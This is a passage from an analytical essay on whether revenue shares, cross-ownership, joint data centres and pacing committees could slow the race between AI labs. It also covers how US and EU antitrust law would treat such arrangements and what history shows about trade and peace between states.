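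A revenue share may do more than a profit share to slow the company that pays it. Suppose B is considering a training run that would cost $10 billion and bring in $11 billion. If B owes A 15 percent of its revenue, it would keep only $9.35 billion, less than the run costs, so it cancels the run. If it owes 15 percent of its profit, it still makes $850 million and goes ahead. But the revenue share would equally discourage B from spending $10 billion on safety tests that protected $11 billion of sales. That makes it a poor way to make a race safer, and it would also raise prices for customers.

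### Building data centres together

Companies that only build computing capacity together would probably develop AI faster. If a shared site made computing a fifth cheaper, a company with $40 billion to spend could buy as much as $50 billion would have bought before. In Gan's scenario, that gain equals about two months of growth in computing power. Each company would still decide how to use its own chips, and the reward for being first would be just as large.

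The lease of Colossus 1, a data centre built for xAI, shows how sharing computing can help a company expand. In May 2026, SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that the site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and that Anthropic badly needed them because demand had grown far faster than it had planned. xAI kept a separate site, Colossus 2, for its own work. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. xAI also rents chips to Google (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*).

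The lease probably moved chips from a lab that couldn't use them well to one that could. It has since grown. TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports that Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

Musk wrote that SpaceX also reserved the right to reclaim the chips if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Either side can also cancel the agreements for any reason on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculates that SpaceX could first give notice in January 2027 on one agreement and in March on the other. SpaceX, a direct competitor, could therefore slow Anthropic down for safety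 or commercial advantage.

### Letting one body divide the chips

A joint venture could go further and decide how much computing power each member uses for training, safety work and customers. This would limit speed directly, whatever the members' incentives. In Gan's high-risk case, cutting each lab's capability research from 50 to 8 percent of its computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. The venture could give the freed computing power to customers, which would tend to lower prices, or hold computing power back from them to keep prices high.

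The limit works only if the body controls nearly all of its members' chips. Suppose a lab puts 60 percent of its computing power into the venture and keeps 40 percent. If the body allows 8 percent of the pooled chips to go to capability research, the lab can still use all the chips it kept, bringing the total to almost 45 percent of its computing power. Google could easily keep chips out of the venture because it has its own data centres and designs its own chips.

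AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that AI would be easiest to slow if competitors merged or cooperated but different companies controlled chips, data, training and the other stages of development. A cautious company at any one stage could then delay the others. Labs that jointly owned their chip supplier would lose that outside check, so a joint venture would be safer if independent directors divided the chips.

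The venture would also need a way to enforce its decisions. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) list as a research direction "shareable execution control", meaning technology that lets several parties decide together whether an AI system runs.

### Votes, lock-ups and triggers

Companies that swap shares have to decide whether the shares carry votes. A non-voting stake changes only the holder's own incentives. A voting stake would also let a careful company press a reckless one to slow down, but a company that was behind could use its votes to hold back the leader. The companies could limit the votes to a few safety questions, such as whether to start a large training run before outside tests are complete. To vote sensibly, they would have to see each other's plans, which would make it harder to race in secret but also easier to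 collude.

A stake also needs a lock-up, a rule that stops the holder from selling. Suppose company A owns $50 billion of shares in company B and has secretly trained a model that will halve B's value. If A can sell before the release, it avoids a $25 billion loss, and the stake gives it no reason to hold back. The lock-up would have to last as long as the race and stop A from betting against B's shares.

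Companies could also make a stake depend on what AI can do. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI once had a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026). The clause apparently ended in April 2026. It would have increased OpenAI's reward for reaching AGI, because OpenAI would no longer have had to share the technology.

A trigger meant to slow a race would do the opposite. For example, three labs could each own 9 percent of each of the other two, and raise this to 33 percent once AI could do most AI research. In the calculation based on Gan's race, the hurdle would fall from 6.25 to 2.25 percent a month just as a lead became most valuable. A lab close to the trigger might slow down to avoid it, which would be welcome, but it might instead hide what its models could do. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer obligations that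 grow smoothly because companies have less reason to try to avoid them. Either way, outside evaluators would have to measure the capability.

### Agreeing on a price

A swap is hard to price when each company expects to win. Suppose A and B each believe they have a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and consider swapping 40 percent of their profits. Each would expect to give up 24 and receive 16. If the swap made both companies careful, each would expect to earn 52.

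Whether the companies agree to the swap depends on how dangerous they think racing is. If they think racing has a 40 percent chance of causing an accident that destroys the prize, it is worth only 36 to each, so both accept the swap. If they think the chance is 10 percent, racing is worth 54 to each and both refuse. In this example, the companies can disagree about who would win and still accept the swap, as long as both think the danger is high.

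Differences in size are harder to overcome. Suppose a leader worth $2 trillion and a follower worth $250 billion exchange $50 billion of shares. The leader gets 20 percent of the follower, but the follower gets only 2.5 percent of the leader. In the two-company auction described earlier, those stakes would slightly increase total spending, from 72 to about 74.5.

For each to own 20 percent of the other, the follower would have to add $350 billion in cash, which is more than its entire value, so the leader would more or less have to give the shares away. That would make financial sense for the leader only if the swap raised the value of both companies by about 21 percent, for example by removing a 17.5 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe them both out.

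## Would shared stakes between AI companies be collusion?

A share swap between two AI labs would have to satisfy competition law. A swap can hurt customers because each lab may compete less hard on its own, or because the labs may find it easier to keep prices up together. Only the second is collusion, but either can make a swap illegal.

### Higher prices without an agreement

Suppose labs A and B each have 20 million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and each subscriber costs $10 a month to serve. Each lab makes a profit of $200 million a month. For every dollar a lab adds to its price, it loses 2 million subscribers, half of whom move to the other lab.

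If A raised its price by 50 cents, its own profit would fall by $500,000 a month, while B would gain half a million subscribers and $5 million. Without a stake in B, A leaves its price alone. If each lab owns 15 percent of the other, the rival weight is 0.15 and A counts B's gain as $750,000, which is more than A loses, so A benefits from the increase. The same holds for B, so both prices settle at about $20.53, and each lab earns about $205 million.

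A merged company would charge $25, so the swap moves prices only about a tenth of the way to the monopoly price. The effect would be larger if more of the subscribers who left one lab joined the other, and smaller if managers gave the stake less than its full weight, as the airline and cereal studies suggest they might.

### Would a stake hold a cartel together?

Suppose A and B secretly agree to charge $25, which earns each of them $225 million a month. A could cheat by offering business customers hidden discounts. At an average price of $21.25, it would earn $253 million a month until B found out. After that, both would go back to competing and earn $200 million a month each. Cheating gains A $28 million a month until B finds out and costs it $25 million a month afterward. If B takes a year to notice, the losses have to last about 13.5 months to cancel the gain, ignoring interest.

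With stakes of 15 percent, A has less to gain from cheating. Its best discount would raise its own profit by about $27 million a month but cost B $48 million, and A now counts about $7 million of that loss as its own, leaving a net gain of $20 million. But the punishment is also milder, costing A about $23 million a month instead of $25 million, because labs with stakes in each other compete less hard after the cartel collapses. The cartel is still more stable overall, since 10.6 months of punishment are now enough to deter A.

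*Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion* (Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel, 2006) models markets where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Competition in these markets drives profit to zero with or without stakes, so stakes can't soften the punishment for cheating on a cartel, which is a return to competition. In the model, an additional stake never makes collusion harder, but it makes collusion easier only if every competitor owns part of at least one rival and other conditions hold. A company with no stake in a rival has as much reason to cheat as before, and one company's cheating is enough to break the cartel. Anthropic owns no part of Google or OpenAI, so in this model the existing stakes in AI companies would not help a cartel that included Anthropic.

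*Non-Controlling Minority Shareholdings and Collusion* (de Haas and Paha, 2020) shows that stakes can also make a cartel less stable in markets where they soften ordinary competition. This is especially likely if a competition authority is good at catching cartels. Suppose A and B each expect fines that average $15 million for every month they collude. Without stakes, colluding earns each lab $10 million a month more than competing. With stakes, it earns only $5 million more, because the labs already get some of the benefit of higher prices legally. To deter a year of undetected cheating, the punishment would have to last about 34 months without stakes and 42 months with them. In this example, stakes weaken the cartel once expected fines exceed about $12 million a month.

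It also matters which company owns the stake. If Google owns part of Anthropic, Google loses money on its shares when it cheats on an agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic has no such loss if it cheats Google, and it can expect gentler retaliation because Google owns some of its shares. De Haas and Paha find that a stake held by a rival makes a company more willing to cheat whenever stakes raise profits under normal competition.

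A competition authority therefore can't assume that a share swap would lead to collusion, or that it would help only with safety. In the calculation based on Fudenberg and Koh's race, stakes made secret racing less profitable for the same reason that they make secret discounts less profitable here.

### A 15 percent swap under US law

Suppose labs A and B each give the other 15 percent of their voting shares and set up a committee of executives from both to decide when either may start a large training run.

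Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, prohibits a company from acquiring any part of another's stock if the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition". It sets no minimum stake. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied it to the chemicals company du Pont, which owned 23 percent of General Motors and supplied it. The 2023 federal merger guidelines list three concerns about minority stakes: influence over the other company, a weaker incentive to compete with it, and access to its confidential information. The pricing example illustrates the weaker incentive, and the committee would also create concerns about influence and access to information.

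Section 7 exempts people who buy stock "solely for investment" and do not use it, by voting or otherwise, to reduce competition. A and B could hardly claim this exemption, because they would be swapping shares to change each other's behaviour. Silent stakes would strengthen their case somewhat. But if the labs said publicly that the swap was meant to slow the race, they would be admitting that it was more than an investment.

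The labs would also have to notify the federal agencies before the swap, because large purchases of voting shares generally require advance notice. Passive investors are exempt for stakes of up to 10 percent, but the agencies don't normally regard a competitor as passive. Purchases of non-voting shares need no advance notice, but section 7 still applies to them.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act prohibits one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, apart from small ones and those with little competing business. The government does not have to prove that prices rose. If A used its shares to put one of its executives on B's board, it would probably break this rule. A committee whose members each worked for only one lab would not, as long as it did not function as a board.

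### Why the committee is riskier than the shares

The committee's main problem is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat price fixing, dividing up markets and limiting output as illegal per se, whatever the justification. An agreement to delay a model could look like a limit on output.

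The legal risk depends on how labs arrange a pause. Felstead considers four versions that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed for labs whose models fail tests for dangerous capabilities:

| Why a lab pauses | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|
| It decides to by itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| It has signed a contract with the other labs | High, and possibly illegal per se |
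| It has promised an auditor, which all the labs share, to pause if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, but better if the tests are objective and the auditor is independent |
| A law requires it | None |

A and B's committee is similar to the contract, and arguably worse, because its members could delay a training run for any reason. Labs that shared an auditor would have a better argument for the rule of reason. Courts have allowed sports teams to agree on rules because there would be no game to sell without them. Labs could similarly argue that customers can't buy a reliably tested model unless the labs agree on tests. They would have a harder time arguing that B must stop its own work because A's model failed.

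The Supreme Court has also ruled out the most natural defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low fees would lead to careless and dangerous designs. The court held that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is bad for the public. The main argument for pacing is that competition makes AI more dangerous, so A and B would instead have to show that their agreement improved competition.

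The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which grew out of the 1984 law that helped Sematech, gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance would pay only for the damage they caused if they lost a suit, instead of three times as much. The Act covers joint experiments, testing and exchanges of research data. It would probably protect A and B if they designed safety tests together.

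The Act would not protect the committee's main work. Felstead points out that it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so it doesn't cover an agreement to delay a release. It also generally excludes agreements that limit members' research outside the venture, except to protect confidential information. This second exclusion matters even more for A and B because the committee would control their separate training runs long before either had a product to sell.

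### The same swap in Europe

EU merger rules apply only when a buyer gains control of a company, and a 15 percent stake is rarely enough for that. In a 2014 white paper, the European Commission considered widening the rules to cover smaller stakes, but it never did. Some member states go further. Germany, for example, can review a smaller stake if it gives the buyer significant influence over a competitor.

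Companies can still be penalised if they use a stake to coordinate. In June 2025 the Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for running a cartel while Delivery Hero owned a minority stake in Glovo. They had agreed not to hire each other's staff, exchanged confidential information and divided up national markets. The Commission found that the stake had made this easier. A and B's committee could create a similar channel for coordination, because it would meet regularly to discuss secret training plans.

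European law also explicitly covers agreements to slow technology. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The collusion concerned the tanks for exhaust-cleaning fluid and did not involve fixing car prices.

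An agreement can escape the prohibition if it brings technical or economic progress, gives customers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. The Commission once allowed makers of washing machines to stop selling their least efficient models because buyers would save electricity and everyone would benefit from less pollution. The pacing committee could similarly argue that a delay lowers the risk of catastrophe. It would have to show that the delay was necessary, which is difficult when experts disagree so much about the danger. The EU also exempts many joint research agreements automatically, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less, and the exemption does not cover agreements to limit output.

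### The case against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street

A US court is considering whether investors can break the law by using minority stakes to slow an industry for a public purpose. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024. They alleged that the three fund managers had bought large stakes in competing coal companies and pressed them to cut production, partly through climate initiatives the managers had joined. Coal prices and the companies' profits rose. The managers denied the claims.

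The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supported the states' view of the law in May 2025. They argued that the investment-only exemption doesn't protect shareholders who use their stock to reduce competition, even if each stake is small. They did not object to ordinary index investing. They also argued that lower carbon emissions would not excuse an agreement to cut output. In August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case continue. His decision established only that the states' allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

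If the states' legal theory is right, A and B would be in a worse position than the fund managers, because the managers can say they bought coal shares to match an index, while A and B would be buying shares to influence a direct competitor. Replacing the swap with a common owner would not solve the problem, because a fund that held shares in five labs and asked each to train more slowly would be doing roughly what the states accuse BlackRock of doing.

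Labs also could not rely on official approval of their deal to last. Texas had blacklisted BlackRock over its environmental policies, but *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes a nearly complete reconciliation with the state's Republican leaders. In May 2026 BlackRock's chief executive appeared with the governor to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians. Official attitudes to a pact between AI companies could shift from approval to hostility just as quickly.

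### Should the law make room for safety agreements?

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks that most joint safety work would survive a court challenge, but that companies avoid it because they can't be sure. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept the labs from testing unreleased models. They could have had other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

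Felstead proposes that Congress amend the research act to allow limits on output if they address a specific danger, end after a fixed time, and go through an open process that others can review. Felstead also proposes exempting exchanges of information about dangerous models, as a 2015 law did for cybersecurity threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill of this kind that would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, also argue for a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security.

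The FTC and the Justice Department could act sooner than Congress. Until they withdrew them in December 2024, the agencies had joint guidelines on which collaborations between competitors they would normally leave alone. These included joint research projects that left at least three other independent research efforts as close substitutes. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. Labs can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge the plan. Letters and guidelines don't bind states or private plaintiffs, who can sue under the same laws.

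The withdrawn research rule shows how competition policy and pacing conflict. If there are five frontier labs, a joint research project between A and B would leave three others, enough to satisfy the rule. But A and B would gain little safety by slowing down while three rivals kept racing. A pact among all five might slow the race, but no lab would be left outside it to offer customers an alternative.

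These proposals would protect meetings, tests and perhaps pauses, but none of them deals with ownership, so A and B's share swap would still have to pass section 7.

The AI companies have asked for much more than guidance. They approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging," the administration means that it fears the companies want to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

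Safety rules could protect incumbents even if they also reduced danger. Suppose the largest labs agree that every frontier model must pass tests that cost $500 million a year, and persuade cloud companies to serve only labs that comply. The tests would cost a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue 1 percent of that revenue, but a newcomer with $1 billion would have to spend half. The newcomer might give up even though its model was no more dangerous than the others.

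Companies have abused safety standards before. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit claimed that plastic conduit was dangerous in a fire, and packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with people who would vote against approving it. A plastic manufacturer sued, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to give the steel companies immunity from antitrust liability. The court accepted that private safety standards can be useful, but only if the process prevents companies with a financial interest from controlling the result.

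Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal exemption for agreed slowdowns, though many would welcome guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for setting anticompetitive standards. Another argued that regulators should not balance competition against safety, because they lack the expertise and the engineers' case arguably forbids it. That expert also feared that if safety could excuse a restraint, people would soon use other political goals to excuse more. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep the public safe.

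New law may be less necessary than the companies suggest. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several routes to coordination, with different degrees of protection and oversight. For example, the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no plan less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose, so the government would at least have to examine a pacing agreement before it took effect.

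Congress has considered a narrower change. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies at an earlier stage of 2026's annual defence bill. The administration's view of the market does not favour a broad exemption. In March, the White House economic official Ryan Baasch called it a blessing that at least five frontier labs kept overtaking one another, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Baasch was arguing against antitrust intervention, but an agreed slowdown would reduce the kind of competition that Baasch praised.

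### Does the White House Accord protect its signatories?

Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's warning that the signatories' regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. The president's signature does not remove those concerns. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials can't grant immunity that Congress has not authorised.

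The research act would help only a little. It protects organisations that set standards through an open process with a balance of interests, a right of appeal and general consensus, but not the companies that take part in them. Six companies that wrote standards for themselves would probably not count as such an organisation anyway.

The Accord's present terms still carry less risk than A and B's committee. Its controls and audits concern how each company checks its own models, and an agreement to test for dangerous behaviour doesn't have to delay anyone. The risk would grow if the companies also used their meetings about testing to discuss release dates or agree not to train larger models until spring. Basu described part of the deal as "police yourselves", and companies that do this together have many opportunities for such conversations.

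### Can anyone tell pacing from price fixing?

Gan recommends that policymakers treat rules on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on price or output, but does not claim that exempting pacing agreements would be harmless. The difference is clear in extreme cases. An agreement to test whether models can build biological weapons does not set prices, and a minimum subscription price improves safety only if the labs spend the money on it.

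Release dates are harder to classify because a new model usually makes older ones cheaper. Suppose a lab charges $20 a month for its best model and would cut that model's price to $10 when it released a better one. If competing labs agree to hold back their new models for six months, a customer who was content with the old model pays an extra $60, and one who wanted the new model has to wait. The labs may never have mentioned prices, and they may have had a good safety reason for the delay.

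Courts have had trouble with such cases even without a safety defence. Michigan accused oil companies of raising prices by conspiring to delay the shift to cleaner energy. A court dismissed the case because it was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused overcharges (Drugmand 2026, *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil*). But a federal judge in New Mexico let customers proceed with the core of a lawsuit accusing shale oil producers of agreeing to slow production (Law360, *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims*). Economists can compare the market price of oil with an estimate of what it would have been without the alleged agreement, but nobody knows what a postponed AI model would have cost or how useful it would have been.

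An authority could make its job easier by allowing limits only on research and checking where the freed computing power went. If a pacing rule cut capability research in Gan's race from 50 to 8 percent of each lab's computing power, each lab could almost double the amount it uses to serve customers. Prices for existing models should then fall, or at least usage limits should loosen. If the labs left the chips idle and raised prices, they would probably be restricting output in the name of safety.

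This check is imperfect, since labs might put the spare chips into safety research or find that demand had grown. It also works less well if the labs own parts of each other, because stakes can raise prices without any agreement, as the 15 percent stakes did in the pricing example. An authority that saw prices rise after a share swap could not easily tell whether the labs were colluding or each was responding to its own stake. Stakes would therefore make a pacing agreement harder to police, even if they also made the labs more willing to keep it.

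A legal limit on the speed of AI development would avoid much of the collusion problem. Companies would not break antitrust law by obeying it, and they would not need a committee to decide when to train models. If they still met in private to discuss release dates, an antitrust authority would have good reason to investigate.

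## Do shared economic interests keep states at peace?

Antitrust law can stop companies from owning too much of each other, but it does little to constrain governments, and the United States and China could keep racing regardless of what American AI companies agreed. The idea that states behave better when they have a financial interest in each other's success is at least as old as Montesquieu, who wrote in 1748 that trade naturally brings peace because it makes two nations dependent on each other. The evidence differs for countries that trade, countries that own property in each other's economies, and countries that put an industry under joint control.

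### Angell and the war of 1914

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable. Much of a modern country's wealth consists of credit and contracts, which an invading army can destroy but not carry home. If German troops looted the Bank of England, the panic would also ruin German businesses that depended on London for credit. Annexing land would not enrich the conqueror either, because the people who lived there would still own it.

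Angell also compared the prices of government bonds that paid the same interest. Investors paid 96 for a Belgian bond and 82 for a German one, and 102 for a Norwegian bond and 81 for a Russian one. They evidently did not think a large army made a country's bonds safer, although the great powers' heavier borrowing may explain part of the gap.

Angell thought that war was irrational, but that leaders might still start one because they believed it would pay. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* uses this to correct the common belief that he declared war impossible just before the First World War. The war of 1914 impoverished most of the winners as well as the losers, which fits Angell's economics quite well. But it counts against the hope that governments will avoid a war because it would be expensive.

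Britain and Germany were important trading partners in 1914 but still went to war. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, argue that this was not a simple failure of trade to keep the peace. The war began in eastern Europe, where economic ties were weak and crises had regularly turned violent. The western powers, whose economies were closely connected, had generally settled their own crises without bloodshed, but their alliances pulled them into the war. To make those alliances credible, they had let partners with much less to lose make the important decisions.

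This explains how the war started better than why it spread. Once Austria-Hungary and Serbia were fighting, trade among Germany, France and Britain did not keep those countries out. The historian William Mulligan puts more of the blame on their governments. None of them wanted a general war, but they built up their armies, fought colonial wars and issued ultimatums, and others responded in kind. Still, trade could make wars rarer without preventing this one, so a single war can't settle the question.

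### Why trade might prevent a war

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) argue in *Investing in the Peace* that the threat of losing trade usually makes no difference to whether countries fight, even though war destroys trade and countries that trade more therefore lose more. In their example, countries A and B quarrel over $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. Fighting would cost A $20 and B anything from nothing to $40, but only B knows its own cost. A offers B part of the money, and B fights if it expects to do better by fighting.

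If A offers $30, B fights whenever its cost of fighting is below $20, so the chance of war is one half. Now suppose a war would also cost each country $10 in lost trade. B becomes more reluctant to fight, but A knows this and offers only $20, so the chance of war is still one half.

However, A's best offer without trade is $40, which earns it $52.50 on average, compared with $50 for an offer of $30. The best offer is also $40 when the countries trade, because A would lose $10 of its own in a war and so has more reason to avoid a low offer. When A offers $40, the chance of war is one quarter without trade and zero with it. In this example, at least, the fear of losing trade keeps the peace if A makes its best offer.

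Gartzke and colleagues think economic ties prevent wars mainly by helping governments show that they are willing to fight. Any government can claim to be willing, but one that is bluffing would rather keep its trade with the enemy. One that is willing expects to lose that trade in a war anyway, so it gives up little by cutting it off early. If a country damages a valuable tie, its opponent therefore has reason to believe the threat and make a better offer.

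Financial ties exposed governments to pressure in two historical crises. In 1911, France sent troops into Morocco and Germany demanded compensation. When talks broke down, French and British investors began to withdraw money from German banks, which caused a financial crisis in Germany by September. Germany accepted French control of Morocco in November. In 1956, Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States sold British pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to emergency loans, and Britain ordered a ceasefire within days.

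The United States would probably not have fought its own allies over Suez, so it isn't clear that the financial pressure replaced a war. The Moroccan settlement also lasted less than three years. But if Gartzke and colleagues are right, governments need ties they can break to show resolve, which is a problem for anyone designing a permanent stake.

### Counting disputes between pairs of countries

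Political scientists usually test these ideas by recording whether each pair of countries began a military dispute in each year. A dispute can be a threat or a show of force as well as a war. Gartzke and colleagues used data from 1951 to 1985 on neighbours and pairs that included a major power, and disputes began in 622 of the 20,990 cases, or about 3 percent. Researchers then test whether disputes were rarer between countries that traded more, after allowing for distance, alliances, military strength and other differences.

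John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that trade reduced conflict between neighbours more than democracy, economic growth or alliances did. *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) extended the period studied back to 1885, which added the years before the First World War.

Katherine Barbieri found that trade went with more conflict, the opposite of Oneal and Russett's result. One reason is that the researchers measured dependence differently. Oneal and Russett compared the trade between two countries with the size of their economies, while Barbieri used the partner's share of a country's total trade. Suppose a fairly closed country's trade equals 4 percent of its economy, and three quarters of that trade is with one neighbour. Its dependence on the neighbour is 75 percent by Barbieri's measure but 3 percent by Oneal and Russett's. An open country whose trade equals 80 percent of its economy,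 with a tenth of it going to the neighbour, scores 10 percent and 8 percent. The two measures therefore rank the countries in opposite order.

*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) points out that Barbieri also did not control for distance. Neighbours trade more with each other and have more to fight about, so trade can appear to cause conflict when the cause is a shared border. Oneal and Russett reported that trade was associated with more conflict only between distant countries when neither was a major power.

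Findings that trade promotes peace may partly reflect the effect of peace on trade, because companies avoid countries where they expect trouble. Barbieri and Jack Levy also found that states often keep trading with their enemies during a war, so a government that goes to war may lose less trade than the theory assumes.

### Trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues add that a country with many trading partners can more easily do without any one of them. Suppose two neighbours each gain 10 from trading with each other. If they have no other partners, each loses the full 10 in a war. If each can replace 7 of that by trading with other countries, it loses only 3 and has less reason to compromise.

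The three economists tested this on conflicts from 1950 to 2000, leaving out mere threats. They compared each year's conflicts with trade four years earlier, so that a fall in trade caused by the fighting would not distort the result. They then estimated the risk of conflict in 2000 for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, and how it would change if trade returned to its 1970 level:

| Trade with each other | Trade with the rest of the world | Chance of a military conflict |
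|---|---|---|
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.81% |
| 2000 level | 2000 level | 4.46% |

Trade between the neighbours reduced the risk a little, but their trade with everyone else increased it by more, so the risk rose by about a fifth overall. For countries further apart, the effect was very small. The model also implies that global trade makes a world war less likely, because it would cut a country off from many partners at once.

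The harmful effect of trade with other countries held up in nearly all of the tests, but the peaceful effect of trade between two countries was less certain. It disappeared when Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times, though they attribute this to poor trade data for countries that had fought. The case for peace through trade is therefore plausible but weaker than its popularity suggests.

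### Fear of losing trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care more about whether their country will be able to trade in the future than about how much it trades now. Suppose a country that depends on imports is worth 100 to its leaders if trade continues, 40 if its suppliers cut it off, and an expected 60 if it goes to war to seize what it needs. Its leaders will stay at peace as long as they think the chance of continued trade is better than one in three. If they think the chance is lower, their dependence on imports gives them a reason to fight. The leaders of a self-sufficient country worth 70 with or without trade would never have that reason, because they would expect only 60 from war.

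A state that depends on trade may go to war when that trade is cut off, as Japan did in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which stopped the supply that summer in response to Japanese expansion. Japan's leaders expected their reserves to run out and went to war to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia, attacking the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect that campaign. But Japan had already been fighting in China for four years, so fear of losing trade can't explain all of its aggression.

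A reviewer in an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of Copeland's book agreed that economic issues are central to world politics but had doubts about both the theory and the choice of evidence. One difficulty is that leaders' expectations are hard to observe. Someone who knows that a war broke out can easily find worried remarks about trade in the years before it.

### Russian gas

Germany made one of the largest recent attempts to secure peace through trade, a policy its politicians called *Wandel durch Handel*, or change through trade. By 2021, about 45 percent of the European Union's imported gas came from Russia. Russia still invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and it cut off most of its pipeline gas to the EU later that year.

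This was a clear failure of the policy, but Russia attacked Ukraine, whose pipelines had once carried most Russian gas to Europe, rather than its main customers. Russia and its European partners had spent years building routes around Ukraine, including the Nord Stream pipelines under the Baltic Sea. Each new route made Russia less dependent on Ukraine, much as trade with other partners does in the model by Martin and colleagues. Even so, Ukraine kept carrying some Russian gas, and Russia kept paying for the transit, until their contract ended at the end of 2024.

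The timing of Russia's losses also mattered. Europe could not replace Russian gas quickly, and high energy prices raised Russia's export income in the first year of the war. The heavier losses came later, when Europe found other suppliers, and by 2023 Russia's share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 15 percent. A government that expects to win within weeks may not care much about customers it will lose over several years.

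Dependence on the gas trade seems to have restrained Europe more than Russia. In 2015, a year after Russia seized Crimea, European energy companies agreed to build Nord Stream 2 with the Russian state company Gazprom. Gas sales to Europe did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2014 or 2022, though nobody can know whether it would have attacked sooner without those sales.

### Owning property in the other country

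The gas trade also included cross-investment. In 2015 the German chemicals company BASF completed an asset swap with Gazprom. BASF got a larger share in Siberian gas fields, and Gazprom took over BASF's gas trading and storage business, including the largest storage site in Germany. In the winter before the 2022 invasion, that site was nearly empty, which left Germany more exposed. BASF later wrote off about €7 billion, mostly on its Russian investments.

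French and German steelmakers owned property in each other's countries before 1914. The German industrialist August Thyssen had invested in iron mines and a steelworks in Normandy, and the French de Wendel family owned a coal mine in Westphalia. When war broke out, the French authorities seized Thyssen's holdings.

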